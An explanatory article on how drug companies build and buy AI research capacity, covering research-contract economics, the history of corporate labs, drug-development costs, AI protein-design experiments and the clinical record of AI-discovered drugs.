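# Corporate AI research teams and competition in pharmaceuticals and other industries

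## Why do companies run their own research teams?

Industrial research is the scientific and engineering work companies do to find new products or cheaper ways of making existing ones. Drug companies depend on it more than most because they must keep replacing their medicines as patents expire. A growing part of this work uses artificial intelligence (AI). Some programs predict the shape of a protein or propose new molecules, while general-purpose language models read papers, write code and plan experiments. Some companies hire machine-learning researchers and buy computers for them. Others pay for access to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, usually through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to a model that its developer runs. Many companies do both, and some developers of frontier models have begun doing industrial research themselves.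 Economists and regulators therefore ask whether a few suppliers of AI, or the few firms able to use it well, could gain power over whole industries.

### Three kinds of firm

An established drug company such as Eli Lilly or Sanofi has sold medicines for generations. It has factories, a sales force and a pipeline of drug candidates in research and clinical trials. Its in-house AI research team, meaning the company's own staff, computers, data and laboratories for making discoveries with AI, serves this existing business.

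A specialist AI drug company is founded to discover medicines using AI. It may have no medicine of its own on the market for years, and it relies on money from investors and fees from larger drug companies. Isomorphic Labs and Insilico Medicine are examples.

AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google train frontier models and sell access to them. If a developer also starts a drug programme, it competes with some of its own customers. This is a form of vertical integration, in which one firm operates at two stages of production, here supplying the model and selling what the model helps to make. One concern is foreclosure, in which a supplier withholds an input from its competitors or gives them a worse version.

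Real companies do not always fit one description. Alphabet owns both Google, an AI developer, and Isomorphic Labs.

### Making research or buying it

A drug company could buy its research from universities, contract laboratories and small biotechnology firms. One reason not to is secrecy. In a 1962 essay, the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that information is hard to trade because a buyer cannot judge its worth before seeing it and has no need to pay afterwards. Patents solve much of this problem for a finished molecule, but they do little for a hunch about which protein drives a disease or a list of compounds that failed. A company that hires an outside laboratory also has to reveal what it is looking for, and the laboratory may have other clients.

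Research is hard to buy by contract because the buyer cannot specify a discovery that nobody has made. In *The Management of Innovation*, Aghion and Tirole (1994) model a research unit and a customer who cannot describe the invention in advance, so they can settle little beyond who will own it. If the customer owns it, the researchers have no claim on its value and little reason to work hard. If the research unit owns it, the two sides bargain over a licence afterwards. Each then expects only part of the value, so the customer has less reason to contribute money and know-how. Ownership should go to whichever side's contribution matters more. A drug company whose own data and chemists contribute most to a discovery therefore has reason to run the laboratory itself, while a company that depends on an outside inventor's idea does better to leave the inventor a stake.

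A research unit without cash cannot buy ownership from a customer with more bargaining power, even where the unit's ownership would lead to more inventions. *The Control of Strategic Alliances* (Merges and Lerner, 1997) found signs of this in 200 contracts between biotechnology firms and drug companies or other biotechnology firms. The smaller party held more control rights when its finances were healthier. The paper's results on how far a project had advanced when the contract was signed fit the theories less well.

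Executives who negotiate research agreements told the economists Lerner and Malmendier that one problem is researchers spending the money on other work (*Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, 2008). In 1993 the biotechnology company Alkermes sued its partner Cortex Pharmaceuticals, alleging that Cortex's work on a drug for spasms of the brain's arteries violated Alkermes's exclusive rights in neurological disorders. A 1978 alliance between ALZA, a drug-delivery company, and the Swiss firm Ciba-Geigy collapsed in 1981 after disputes over what ALZA's scientists published and with whom they worked.

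If the partners can name a lead molecule at the outset, the contract can list the experiments, which mostly keeps the researchers from drifting to other work. Otherwise, Lerner and Malmendier calculate, the best contract lets the drug company end the deal whenever it likes and take broad rights to the research, but only if it pays. The threat of losing those rights keeps the researchers on the project, and the payment discourages the drug company from leaving just to collect the results. Across 580 biotechnology agreements, such clauses were more common where the partners had no specifiable lead molecule. As the theory predicts, the pattern was strongest among research firms short of cash. It was statistically insignificant among those with plenty, but so was the difference between the two groups. Companies can therefore buy open-ended research, but in the model they keep less of the profit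 than they would if the contract could fully specify the work.

A company that runs its own research team can decide what its scientists study, but it has to pay them more. Scientists like choosing their own problems and accept lower pay where they can. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, take this from Scott Stern's study of new biology PhDs with several job offers each, and they model when control is worth the higher wages. Let R be the wage a scientist accepts for freely chosen work, z the extra pay needed for unwelcome work, and α the chance that the work the scientist prefers is also the work that moves the project forward. A university lets the scientist choose, so it pays R and gets useful work with probability α. A company assigns the work, so it pays R + (1 − α)z on average and gets useful work every time.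 If one scientist doing useful work succeeds with probability p, and reaching the next stage is worth V, the company's advantage is (1 − α)(pV − z), which is positive whenever pV exceeds z.

One illustration is a drug worth $10 billion that must pass ten stages of research. Wages hardly matter at the last stage, and the company wants everyone on the task. At the first stage, there may be only a one-in-a-thousand chance that the other nine stages will succeed, so passing it is worth about $10 million. Paying each scientist $200,000 when a university pays $100,000 is then a serious cost. On this reasoning, companies should leave the early stages to universities and take over research as it nears a product.

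### Learning from other people's research

Some companies do early-stage science and let the results become public. The best-known explanation comes from Cohen and Levinthal (1990), who argue in *Absorptive Capacity* that doing research also teaches a firm to understand other people's research. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise, understand and use knowledge produced outside it, and they trace it largely to what the firm already knows.

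A firm can hire experts or buy another company, but Cohen and Levinthal think this works only up to a point, because much of the necessary knowledge is about the firm's own routines and problems, and about who knows what within it. A few specialists also cannot absorb outside knowledge on behalf of the whole firm, because they have to explain what they learn to colleagues, who need enough background to follow. This suggests that a drug company's machine-learning group, however good, will achieve little if the chemists cannot understand its results.

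Postponing research is expensive too. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field loses the ability to tell which developments matter, so it sees no reason to start again. If it later recognizes an important development, catching up costs more than keeping up would have. Cohen and Levinthal call this "lockout" and connect it with calculator makers, a number of which left the business when electronics replaced electromechanical parts.

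Cohen and Levinthal could not observe absorptive capacity, a firm's ability to recognize and use outside knowledge, so they asked instead whether firms do more research where outside knowledge is harder to digest. They measured research spending as a share of sales in 1,719 business units of 318 American manufacturers in 1975–1977. Spending was higher where research managers rated basic sciences such as biology and chemistry as important to their industry. It was not higher where they rated applied sciences as important, presumably because applied results are already closer to what a firm needs. Computer science was an exception. Spending was higher where managers rated it as important, and Cohen and Levinthal suggested that the field's rapid pace was the reason. In chemicals, the industry group that includes pharmaceuticals, firms spent more on research where knowledge leaked more freely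 between rivals, although economists had usually expected leaks to discourage research. These patterns fit the theory that firms do research partly to learn from others, but they do not establish that the firms that spent more learned more.

AI complicates the choice between making and buying, since a firm that buys a model may still have to invent a use for it. Castellacci (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, uses the term co-invention for developing an application that is new to its market with technology the firm did not create. His example is the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which applied an assistant sold by the software company SAP to 200,000 pages of KPMG's own records of past software migrations. Coding errors fell by half, and consultants reported saving about ninety minutes a day. These figures come from a World Economic Forum showcase, so they describe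 a success rather than a typical result. Competitors can buy the same assistant but not KPMG's records. Castellacci calls the opposite approach internalisation, where a firm builds in-house a kind of AI it could have bought. Internalisation mainly requires specialists and computing infrastructure, while co-invention depends more on people who know the business.

### The rise and retreat of the corporate laboratory

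German chemical firms began hiring academic chemists in the late 1860s. About a decade later, Thomas Edison opened his laboratory at Menlo Park, New Jersey, where chemists and physicists worked beside machinists and glassblowers. General Electric founded its research laboratory in 1900, and AT&T, Kodak and DuPont followed. In *The New Architecture of American Innovation*, an interview from Duke University's Fuqua School of Business, Duke economist Ashish Arora credits such laboratories with nylon, the transistor and statins. In *Industrial Research Labs Powered the Golden Age of U.S. Innovation* (2026), Harvard's Growth Lab reported, based on an analysis of 1.6 million patents, that the early laboratories and their professional engineers set off a surge of novel inventions.

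Early corporate research in the United States was probably meant to fill gaps in university science rather than to absorb it. *The Rise of Scientific Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) finds that companies in the 1920s and 1930s invested most in the disciplines where American universities lagged behind the world's best. The companies that invested were typically large, close to the technological frontier and in concentrated industries. *The Rise of Absorptive Research in Corporate America* (Arora, Belenzon and colleagues, 2025) sorts firms in the decades after the Second World War by their research behaviour. A small group of "Leaders" did frontier science in the hope of breakthroughs. They also had more market power and benefited from government contracts. "Absorbers" ran laboratories mainly to use outside discoveries, much as Cohen and Levinthal describe.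 "Followers" made small improvements with older knowledge.

Then most large firms withdrew from basic science. Universities had grown, and a 1980 law, the Bayh-Dole Act, let them patent discoveries from government-funded research. Start-ups could now commercialise those discoveries, so established firms had less need of their own laboratories to interpret them. Companies also captured less of the return on their own science. A chart in *The Changing Structure of American Innovation*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), shows rivals' citations of company research rising about tenfold by 2015, while the company's own citations rose only about fivefold. Arora also points to the decline of government procurement after the Cold War and pressure from antitrust enforcement and financial markets.

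Universities now produce much of the science, start-ups turn it into candidate products, and large firms develop and sell them. Arora thinks this division of labour works well in biopharmaceuticals, where investors can use clear technical milestones to decide whether to continue. It works less well in advanced materials. In *The reorganization of the American innovation ecosystem*, Arora, Belenzon and colleagues (2025) found that patents draw less on novel science than they used to, and that this decline is correlated with large firms' withdrawal from research. The withdrawal may not have caused the decline, since firms may also have left fields that had become harder to exploit. Start-ups with venture capital have reversed the decline in the fields they entered, but they have largely stayed out of chemicals and materials. Some projects still seem to need a large laboratory. Arora's example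 is Google's machine translation, which required linguists, programmers and engineers who could design a new type of chip. He finds it hard to imagine a start-up doing that.

### Do dominant firms invent more or less?

Economists have long argued over whether a firm with market power, the ability to keep prices above or quality below what competition would allow, has more reason to invent than a challenger. Two classic arguments give opposite answers. In a made-up example that can illustrate both, a company sells the only drug for a disease and earns $100 million a year from it. If the company also brought out a better drug, it would earn $150 million in total. If an outsider brought out the better drug instead, competition would lower prices, and the outsider would earn $80 million and the original company $30 million.

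In the same 1962 essay, Arrow compared a monopolist protected from entry with firms that had no monopoly profit to lose. In the example, the protected monopolist gains only $50 million from the better drug because the new profit partly replaces the old, while the outsider gains $80 million. If the research costs the equivalent of $60 million a year, only the outsider will do it.

Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued in 1982 that an incumbent often has to consider that someone else could make the invention. If a monopolist would earn $150 million by owning the new drug but only $30 million if an outsider owned it, it would pay up to $120 million for the drug. That is more than the outsider could justify, because a single seller can earn at least as much as two competing sellers earn together. The incumbent may even patent the invention and leave it unused.

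An incumbent's investment in research depends heavily on whether it believes a challenger is a threat, and also on how uncertain the research is. Jennifer Reinganum showed in 1983 that when nobody knows who will succeed or when, the incumbent tends to invest less than its challenger in an invention that would make the old product obsolete, because success would only end its current profits sooner. Both arguments leave out complementary assets, such as trial expertise, factories and a sales force, which can make the same invention worth more to an established firm.

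Market power is hard to observe, so regulators often start by measuring concentration, the extent to which a few firms account for a market's sales. The usual measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of the firms' percentage shares. If four firms have 40, 30, 20 and 10% of sales, the index is 1,600 + 900 + 400 + 100 = 3,000. If the two smallest merged, it would rise to 3,400. A market with ten equal firms has an index of 1,000, and one with a single seller has an index of 10,000. Under the merger guidelines that US regulators issued in 2023, a market is highly concentrated if its index is above 1,800.

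Measured market concentration depends heavily on how the market is defined. A company with 2% of the world's drug sales may be the only seller of a treatment for a particular disease. Similarly, the AI market looks far less concentrated if every available model is counted than if only frontier models are.

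## What does AI speed up in drug research, and what does it not?

Most drug projects fail, and the few that succeed usually take more than a decade. In *How to improve R&D productivity* (2010), Paul and colleagues at Eli Lilly modelled the process using Lilly's figures and benchmarks from other large drug companies. The prices are old, but the proportions still give a fair idea of where the time and money go. The last column of the table gives the number of projects a company must start at each stage to get one approved drug.

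| Stage | Years | Cost per project ($ million) | Chance of passing | Projects per approved drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target-to-hit: find a molecule that acts on the target | 1.0 | 1 | 80% | 24.3 |
| Hit-to-lead: pick and improve the best molecules | 1.5 | 2.5 | 75% | 19.4 |
| Lead optimisation: turn one into a possible drug | 2.0 | 10 | 85% | 14.6 |
| Preclinical: test safety in animals | 1.0 | 5 | 69% | 12.4 |
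| Phase 1: test safety in a few dozen people | 1.5 | 15 | 54% | 8.6 |
| Phase 2: test whether it works in patients | 2.5 | 40 | 34% | 4.6 |
| Phase 3: confirm this in a large trial | 2.5 | 150 | 70% | 1.6 |
| Submission to launch: regulatory review | 1.5 | 40 | 91% | 1.1 |

On these figures, a successful project takes 13.5 years, and about one project in 24 reaches the market. Only about 12% of drugs that enter human trials win approval.

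### From target to approval

A programme starts with a target, usually a protein that researchers think drives a disease. Paul and colleagues left this step out of their model. AI helps here mainly by narrowing the search. Insilico Medicine, for example, chose a protein called TNIK as a target for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs, using software that ranks genes by their activity in diseased tissue and by what researchers have published about them. Language models can also process far more papers than a biologist can. But nobody knows whether the target was a good choice until patients take a drug that acts on it, at least seven years later on the timings above.

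Chemists then look for a hit, a molecule with some effect on the target. Traditionally, they test a library of hundreds of thousands of compounds. Programs such as Google DeepMind's AlphaFold now predict the target's shape, and other programs estimate which of millions of hypothetical compounds would fit it. A laboratory then has to make and test only the most promising ones.

A hit is rarely good enough to be a drug. Chemists alter it repeatedly to make it stronger, safer and easier for the body to absorb, and each round means making and testing new compounds. AI can predict which changes are worth trying. Insilico has reported that it took 12 to 18 months to reach a candidate for animal testing and made 60 to 200 molecules per programme. The three stages before animal testing take 4.5 years in Paul and colleagues' model.

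AI could also save time on routine analysis, because chemists must check the identity and purity of every compound they make. In *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026), Anthropic describes giving its model Claude Opus 5 a contract laboratory's raw instrument files for one compound. The model returned the two analyses in 23 and 19 minutes and put the purity at 96.4%, against the laboratory's 96.33%. A chemist typically needs half an hour to an hour per sample. The laboratory's report had arrived four days after the first measurement, largely because the laboratory handles molecules one at a time and does other work in between. A test on one compound doesn't establish much about reliability, but it does show that AI could save time on this work.

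AI has changed the later stages less. Some programs predict whether a compound will be toxic, but regulators still want animal data for most drugs, and some of those studies dose rats for months. In human trials, companies use AI to choose hospitals, find eligible patients in medical records and draft documents, but they still have to recruit the patients and wait to see what happens to them. The three phases of human trials take 6.5 of the 13.5 years and about 63% of the money. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then aims to decide on a standard application about ten months after accepting it, or six months for a priority one. Anthropic itself wrote that many of the obstacles to faster drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability.

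### Two protein-design experiments

The most detailed laboratory evidence on general-purpose models comes from the early, cheap part of drug research. In 2026, both Anthropic and OpenAI had their models design minibinders, small proteins that stick to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by sticking to a protein and blocking it. Designing a binder has traditionally taken a specialist weeks or months per target.

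Anthropic used two models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Mythos Preview, and asked for 30 protein designs per target. In one setup, a model worked on all its targets in a single 48-hour session with up to 12,500 hours of Nvidia H100 chip time. In another, Mythos Preview had 24 hours and up to 2,500 chip-hours for each target. Anthropic's staff wrote a long opening prompt and supplied papers on protein design. After that, they approved access requests and kept the computers running but gave no scientific advice. Claude used publicly available programs to propose a shape, assign amino acids to it and predict whether the result would bind, then selected the designs to make. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, produced the proteins and tested them in their labs.

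Of 1,320 designs, 354 bound, and they covered 14 of the 15 targets. Mythos Preview had a success rate of 35.1% when it worked on one target at a time and 26.7% when it worked on all of them together. Opus 4.8's rate on all of them together was 22.6%. Anthropic calculated from a public database that 10 to 15% is typical. For at least six targets, some designs bound with high affinity, which Anthropic defined as a dissociation constant below 10 nanomolar. This constant is the concentration at which a binder occupies half of its target, so a lower number means tighter binding and, in a drug, usually a smaller dose. Against RBX1, a protein that helps cells destroy other proteins, 40% of Mythos Preview's single-target designs bound, compared with 3.7% of the entries in an earlier competition run by Adaptyv Bio. The model's top-ranked design also bound more tightly than the competition's winner.

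None of the 90 designs against maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface gives a binder little to hold, was confirmed to bind. Opus 4.8 produced binders for TNFα, the inflammation protein that the arthritis drug Humira blocks, but the generally stronger Mythos Preview did not, and Anthropic does not know why. Anthropic left out a sixteenth target because the protein clumped together and made the data inconclusive.

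The comparison with a typical rate of 10 to 15% is rough. Most of the targets were well-studied standard benchmarks, and the database average comes from teams with different targets and budgets. A stricter test would give an experienced protein engineer the same programs and chip-hours. But even if the engineer did equally well, Claude would have saved most of the engineer's time. Wet-lab work would still take weeks whatever software was used, as The Next Web pointed out in *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*.

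In OpenAI's study, *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, the model did more of the design work itself. GPT-6.2 worked out the shapes of the binders by reasoning and writing ordinary code, without a specialised design program. One specialised program then assigned the amino acids, and two others filtered the candidates. OpenAI's partner, the protein company Onava, made and tested 322 of them, and 35 (10.9%) bound. All five targets had at least one binder, but Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins*, reported that 18 of the 35 bound one target, IL-17A, and only one bound TrkA. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), compared the 10.9% with the 19% in the original paper on RFdiffusion, a specialised protein-design program.

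GPT-6 models did much better when they began with a protein that already worked. They rewrote the binding loops of six nanobodies, which are small antibodies, and 128 of 182 new versions still bound. They also redesigned fragments of antibodies used as medicines, and 179 of 272 still bound. This is easier than inventing a binder, but drug companies often need to do it to improve antibodies they already own.

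OpenAI's computer-only results were mixed too. On MotifBench, a test of designing proteins around a required structural feature, its latest internal model succeeded with 43.7% of designs, compared with 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. The models did poorly at predicting a protein's whole structure from its amino acids. The best internal model averaged 0.38 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.93 for the specialised program ESMFold2. Some of the test structures were public, so the models may have memorised answers. In an account of its earlier work with the biotechnology company Retro Biosciences, OpenAI had warned that computer-only tests of protein models are often of limited value because better scores may not carry over to the laboratory.

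The two success rates do not show that Claude is a better protein designer than GPT-6.2. Claude operated specialised programs throughout, while GPT-6.2 did part of those programs' job itself. Four of OpenAI's five targets were also among Anthropic's 15, but different companies tested the designs. In both cases, a general-purpose model did work that had previously needed a computational specialist. Companies without such specialists could benefit most, provided they have a laboratory to test the designs or can hire one.

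### Why binding is only an early step

Once a company has a molecule that binds to its target, it has roughly completed the first stage in the table. That stage costs about $1 million per project and, once failures are included, makes up about 3% of the total cost of an approved drug.

A binder can still fail as a medicine. It may stick to a part of the target that has no effect on the disease, or to other proteins, causing side effects. The kidneys tend to clear small proteins from the blood quickly, and the immune system may attack an unfamiliar protein. The company must also be able to manufacture the drug in quantity. OpenAI published no data on its designs' binding strength, potency or toxicity. Anthropic measured binding strength but acknowledged that minibinders are not a standard type of drug and that, even for standard types, a tight binder is only the first step towards a drug-like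 molecule.

The larger problem is that the target may not matter to the disease. A molecule that binds perfectly to the wrong protein is useless as a treatment, and no binding experiment would reveal the mistake. Computers can often check mathematical proofs, but biologists have to run experiments. Axios's *GPT-5 demonstrates ability to do novel lab work* (2025) gave this dependence on laboratory work as the reason AI had made slower gains in biology than in mathematics or physics. Testing whether a drug target matters to the disease ultimately requires a trial in patients.

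### What counts as an AI-discovered drug?

By October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to *AI Drug Discovery FDA Approvals* (2026) by IntuitionLabs, which sells AI services to drug companies. IntuitionLabs considers Insilico's rentosertib the furthest along, but Takeda's psoriasis pill zasocitinib, which often appears on lists of AI-discovered drugs, is already under FDA review.

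The disagreement is about what counts as an AI-discovered drug. Insilico used AI both to pick rentosertib's target, TNIK, and to design the molecule. The biotechnology company Nimbus Therapeutics designed zasocitinib with Schrödinger software that calculates from the laws of physics how strongly a molecule will bind. Machine learning extends the calculations to more molecules. Zasocitinib's target, an immune protein called TYK2, was already well known, and Bristol Myers Squibb had developed a drug against it, deucravacitinib (sold as Sotyktu).

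If a drug counts as "AI-discovered" only when AI chose its target, very few drugs qualify. If the term covers any drug that software substantially shaped, it will soon include nearly all new drugs, since chemists at most large companies use such software. Many counts avoid this problem by classifying the company instead of the drug, but they then exclude a drug that Eli Lilly's chemists designed with AI and may include an old compound for which a specialist AI drug company has found a new use.

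### The record in patients

*How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), by Jayatunga and colleagues, is the best-known count of trial results for molecules from companies founded around AI. Of the molecules that completed phase 1, 80 to 90% succeeded, well above the historical average. In phase 2, about 40% succeeded, which is about the same as the historical average. Jayatunga and colleagues concluded that AI is good at producing molecules with the properties a drug needs.

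These percentages come from small samples. In phase 1, 21 of 24 molecules succeeded, and in phase 2, 4 of 10 did. The true phase 2 rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 74%, which could mean either a large improvement or a decline. The phase 1 rate is more convincing, but AI may not be the only reason for it. Companies that work on familiar targets run into fewer safety surprises. A start-up with one drug also has more reason than a large company to call an unclear phase 1 result a success and continue to phase 2.

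Later evidence has not changed this picture much. According to IntuitionLabs, the researchers who ran the rentosertib trial wrote in 2025 that AI-discovered drugs had failed in phase 2 about as often as others. The first AI-designed drugs are only now reaching phase 3, so they have no track record there, according to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center. AI-discovered molecules also make up only about 1% of drugs in clinical development, or 67 of 6,147, by a count that IntuitionLabs attributes to the 2024 analysis.

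*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a phase 2a trial of rentosertib in 71 people in China with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. Patients took one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks. The trial was mainly a test of safety. Side effects occurred in 72% of patients on the lowest dose and 83% on the two higher doses, compared with 71% on the placebo. Some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. The researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath, which normally falls as the disease progresses. It rose by an average of 98 millilitres in patients on the highest once-daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in those on the placebo.

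The result is encouraging, but each group had only 17 or 18 patients, and the uncertainty ranges for the two groups overlap. Twelve weeks is also short for a disease that progresses over years. According to IntuitionLabs, Insilico had announced and registered a phase 3 trial by mid-2026. If the trial succeeds, it will be the strongest evidence so far that AI can find a new target as well as a new molecule.

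Zasocitinib has much stronger clinical evidence. Its phase 3 data cover nearly 3,000 people, according to HCPLive's *Are Oral Treatments Changing Psoriasis Care?* (2026). In June 2026 it beat Bristol Myers Squibb's deucravacitinib in a direct comparison, according to Gardner's *Takeda’s $4B TYK2 drug tops Bristol Myers’ Sotyktu in head-to-head test* (2026). After 16 weeks, 36.5% of patients on zasocitinib had completely clear skin, against 13.9% on deucravacitinib. In *Why Zasocitinib Outperformed Deucravacitinib in New Plaque Psoriasis Data* (2026), Linda Stein Gold, the trial's principal investigator, credited zasocitinib's greater selectivity for TYK2 and its longer-lasting effect. The FDA is due to decide on the drug in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026).

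Both properties depend on the molecule's design, which is where Nimbus's software could help. The trial therefore supports the view that computation can make a better drug for a target researchers already understand. It provides no evidence about choosing new targets, because Bristol Myers Squibb's drug had already shown that blocking TYK2 treats psoriasis.

Several other programmes have stopped:

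- DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder from Exscientia and the Japanese company Sumitomo, was widely described in 2020 as the first AI-designed molecule to enter human trials. Sumitomo dropped it after phase 1.
- BenevolentAI's eczema cream BEN-2293 was safe in a phase 2a trial in 2023 but reduced neither itching nor inflammation.
- Recursion ended work on REC-994, a treatment for malformed blood vessels in the brain, in 2025, when longer follow-up failed to confirm early signs of benefit.
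- Schrödinger stopped its leukaemia drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two patients died from causes related to the treatment.

Most drugs fail, so four failures are weak evidence against AI, but the reasons for them are informative. BEN-2293 and REC-994 were safe enough but did not help patients, the usual reason for failure in phase 2. SGR-2921 came from the company whose software helped produce zasocitinib, but better predictions of binding did not prevent a dangerous side effect.

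### Which saving matters most?

The figures from Paul and colleagues can be used to estimate what different improvements would be worth. To get one approval, a company needs 1 ÷ 0.91 = 1.1 submissions, which require 1.1 ÷ 0.70 = 1.6 drugs in phase 3, and so on back to 24.3 projects at the start. The cost of each stage is the cost per project times the number of projects. Phase 2, for example, costs $40 million × 4.6, or about $185 million per approved drug. The eight stages together cost $873 million.

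If AI halved the cost of all four stages before human trials, it would save about $140 million of the $281 million those stages cost per approved drug. The total cost per approved drug would fall by 16% to $733 million.

If instead the early stages cost as much as before but the success rate in phase 2 rises from 34% to 50%, the company needs 3.1 drugs in phase 2 rather than 4.6, and 16.5 projects at the start rather than 24.3. Everything up to and including phase 2 becomes 32% cheaper, and the total cost per approved drug falls by 22% to $683 million. Preclinical costs would have to fall by more than two-thirds to save as much. Even if they fell to zero, an approved drug would cost $592 million.

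These sums leave out the cost of waiting. Money a company spends on a project in its first year earns nothing for more than a decade, and investors could have put it elsewhere. Paul and colleagues allowed for this by adding 11% a year to each cost until launch, which raised the total from $873 million to $1,778 million. The table applies the same method to several improvements. In the last row, the phase 1 success rate rises to 85%, the middle of the range Jayatunga and colleagues found.

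| Change | Cost per approved drug ($ million) | With 11% a year for waiting ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 873 | 1,778 |
| Halve the cost of the four stages before human trials | 733 | 1,366 |
| Halve both the cost and the duration of those stages | 733 | 1,318 |
| Raise phase 2 success from 34% to 50% | 683 | 1,325 |
| Raise phase 1 success from 54% to 85% | 724 | 1,378 |

Once the cost of waiting is included, making early research both cheaper and twice as fast is worth about as much as the improvement in phase 2. The faster company also reaches the market 2.75 years sooner, which could be worth a great deal if a rival is working on the same target. So the common claim that faster discovery hardly matters because trials take most of the time and money is too strong. The evidence that AI has improved phase 2 success is weak, but a company that gets both improvements would do far better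 than one that gets only one.

The model also treats the stages as independent, which they are not. Cheaper discovery might raise phase 2 success, because a company could test more targets and make good drugs for proteins that were previously too difficult. Minikel and colleagues found in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success* (2024) that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in trials if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. AI that makes such targets easier to reach would improve the odds in phase 2 without any new understanding of disease. But companies may also use cheap discovery to send more mediocre candidates into expensive trials, which would lower the average success rate.

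### Research costs are still rising

Industry-wide figures show no cost savings so far. Deloitte's *Navigating the GLP-1 boom* (2026), an annual analysis of 20 of the largest drug companies, reports that the average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch, including failures, rose from $2.23 billion in 2024 to $2.67 billion in 2025. Seventeen of the 20 companies spent more on research, while the number of drugs in late-stage development fell by 4.6%.

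Deloitte's cost estimate is well above that of Paul and colleagues, partly because Deloitte counts all of a company's research spending, including the search for targets. If the proportions in Paul and colleagues' model still hold, halving the cost of the stages before human trials would save about $430 million of Deloitte's $2,671 million, roughly the amount by which Deloitte's figure rose in 2025 alone.

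Deloitte also estimates the internal rate of return, the interest rate at which forecast income from late-stage drugs would exactly repay the cost of developing them. This return rose from 5.9% in 2024 to 7.0% in 2025. Nearly all the improvement came from GLP-1 drugs, a class of treatments for obesity and diabetes, and related combinations. Without them, the return fell from 3.8% to 2.9%, and the average drug's forecast peak sales were $353 million a year instead of $598 million. Even 7.0% is below the 11% that Paul and colleagues assumed investors could earn elsewhere.

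Colin Terry, a partner at Deloitte, said that AI had not yet reduced research costs or sped up development across the industry, and was probably one of the reasons the cost per drug was rising. Deloitte attributes the disappointing results to companies running separate pilot projects in each department, and recommends integrating AI across the whole company. This may be right, but Deloitte also makes money by helping companies do that.

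Timing is a simpler explanation. On the schedule in Paul and colleagues' model, a drug that entered phase 3 in 2025 would have begun as a project in about 2015, years before AlphaFold succeeded at predicting protein structures and before language models were of much use to chemists. Deloitte's figures therefore include what companies now spend on AI but almost none of the drugs this spending may produce.

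## How do drug companies build AI research capacity?

Deloitte advises companies to integrate AI across the whole business. In research, this means connecting activities that usually belong to separate departments. Models need data and computing power. A wet lab, which runs physical experiments with chemicals, cells or animals, has to test the models' predictions and return the results in a form the models can use. Scientists have to decide which questions are worth the effort.

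### Data, computers, models and people

Any company can download the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of protein structures, but a company's private records are harder for competitors to match. They include the compounds its chemists made, tested and abandoned, which journals rarely publish. These failures are useful because a model trained only on successful compounds has no failed ones to compare them with.

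Old records often make poor training data because laboratories measured the same property in different ways over the years. Other data that companies need do not exist yet. Relation Therapeutics, a London start-up, is building a model to predict how human cells respond to drugs and genetic changes. In July 2026 the British drug company GSK agreed to pay it up to $110 million to help produce the training data. *Relation unveils MORGAN, a cell model, plus a $110M GSK deal* (Dina, 2026) describes the existing data as scarce, messy and inconsistent.

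The computing a company needs depends on how it uses AI models. If it sends questions to a frontier model through an API, the model runs on the developer's computers. If it trains a biological model on its own data, it needs a large cluster of specialised chips, which it can buy, or rent from a cloud provider.

Most systems combine specialist models of proteins and molecules with general-purpose language models, which increasingly operate the specialist ones. Anthropic's Claude Science, released in June 2026, works this way. In pharmaphorum's *The Claude effect*, Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads Anthropic's life sciences work, calls it a "front door" to other scientific tools.

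Alistair Henry, head of research and development at the Belgian drug company UCB, told pharmaphorum that software can help rank hypotheses but that people still have to choose among them. Henry guesses that people understand less than 20% of human biology. He also recalls many papers whose assumptions turned out to be wrong, and language models learn from those same papers.

### One design-test-learn cycle

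These parts work together in a cycle, which companies often call "lab-in-the-loop". GSK went through most of one when it tested the software of Chai Discovery, a start-up founded in 2024 that designs antibodies with AI. Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI孵化的AI制药独角兽，9个月征服6家跨国药企，捅破行业天花板* (2026) gives an account of the test, which began in February 2026. A complete cycle has five steps:

1. Scientists choose a target and decide what the drug must do to it. GSK picked targets that it cared about and thought Chai's software could handle.
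2. The model proposes designs. Chai sent GSK amino-acid sequences for antibodies. The designs were "zero-shot", which means the model had no laboratory results for antibodies against those targets.
3. The wet lab makes the molecules and measures them. GSK did this in its own laboratories and found at least one binder for every target.
4. The measurements go back to the model, failures included. Engineers can use them to fine-tune the model, which means continuing its training on a small, specific set of data, or simply to decide which designs to try next.
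5. Scientists decide whether to run another round, change the target or stop.

GSK stopped its test before the fourth step because it wanted to judge the software. Christopher Austin, a senior GSK research executive, had been impressed by Chai's 2025 paper but had not believed it. He said the test results exceeded expectations, and GSK signed a contract in October. Such a test is a good way around Arrow's problem that a buyer cannot judge information before seeing it. It also requires absorptive capacity, because a company without its own protein laboratory would have had to trust Chai's figures or pay someone else to check them.

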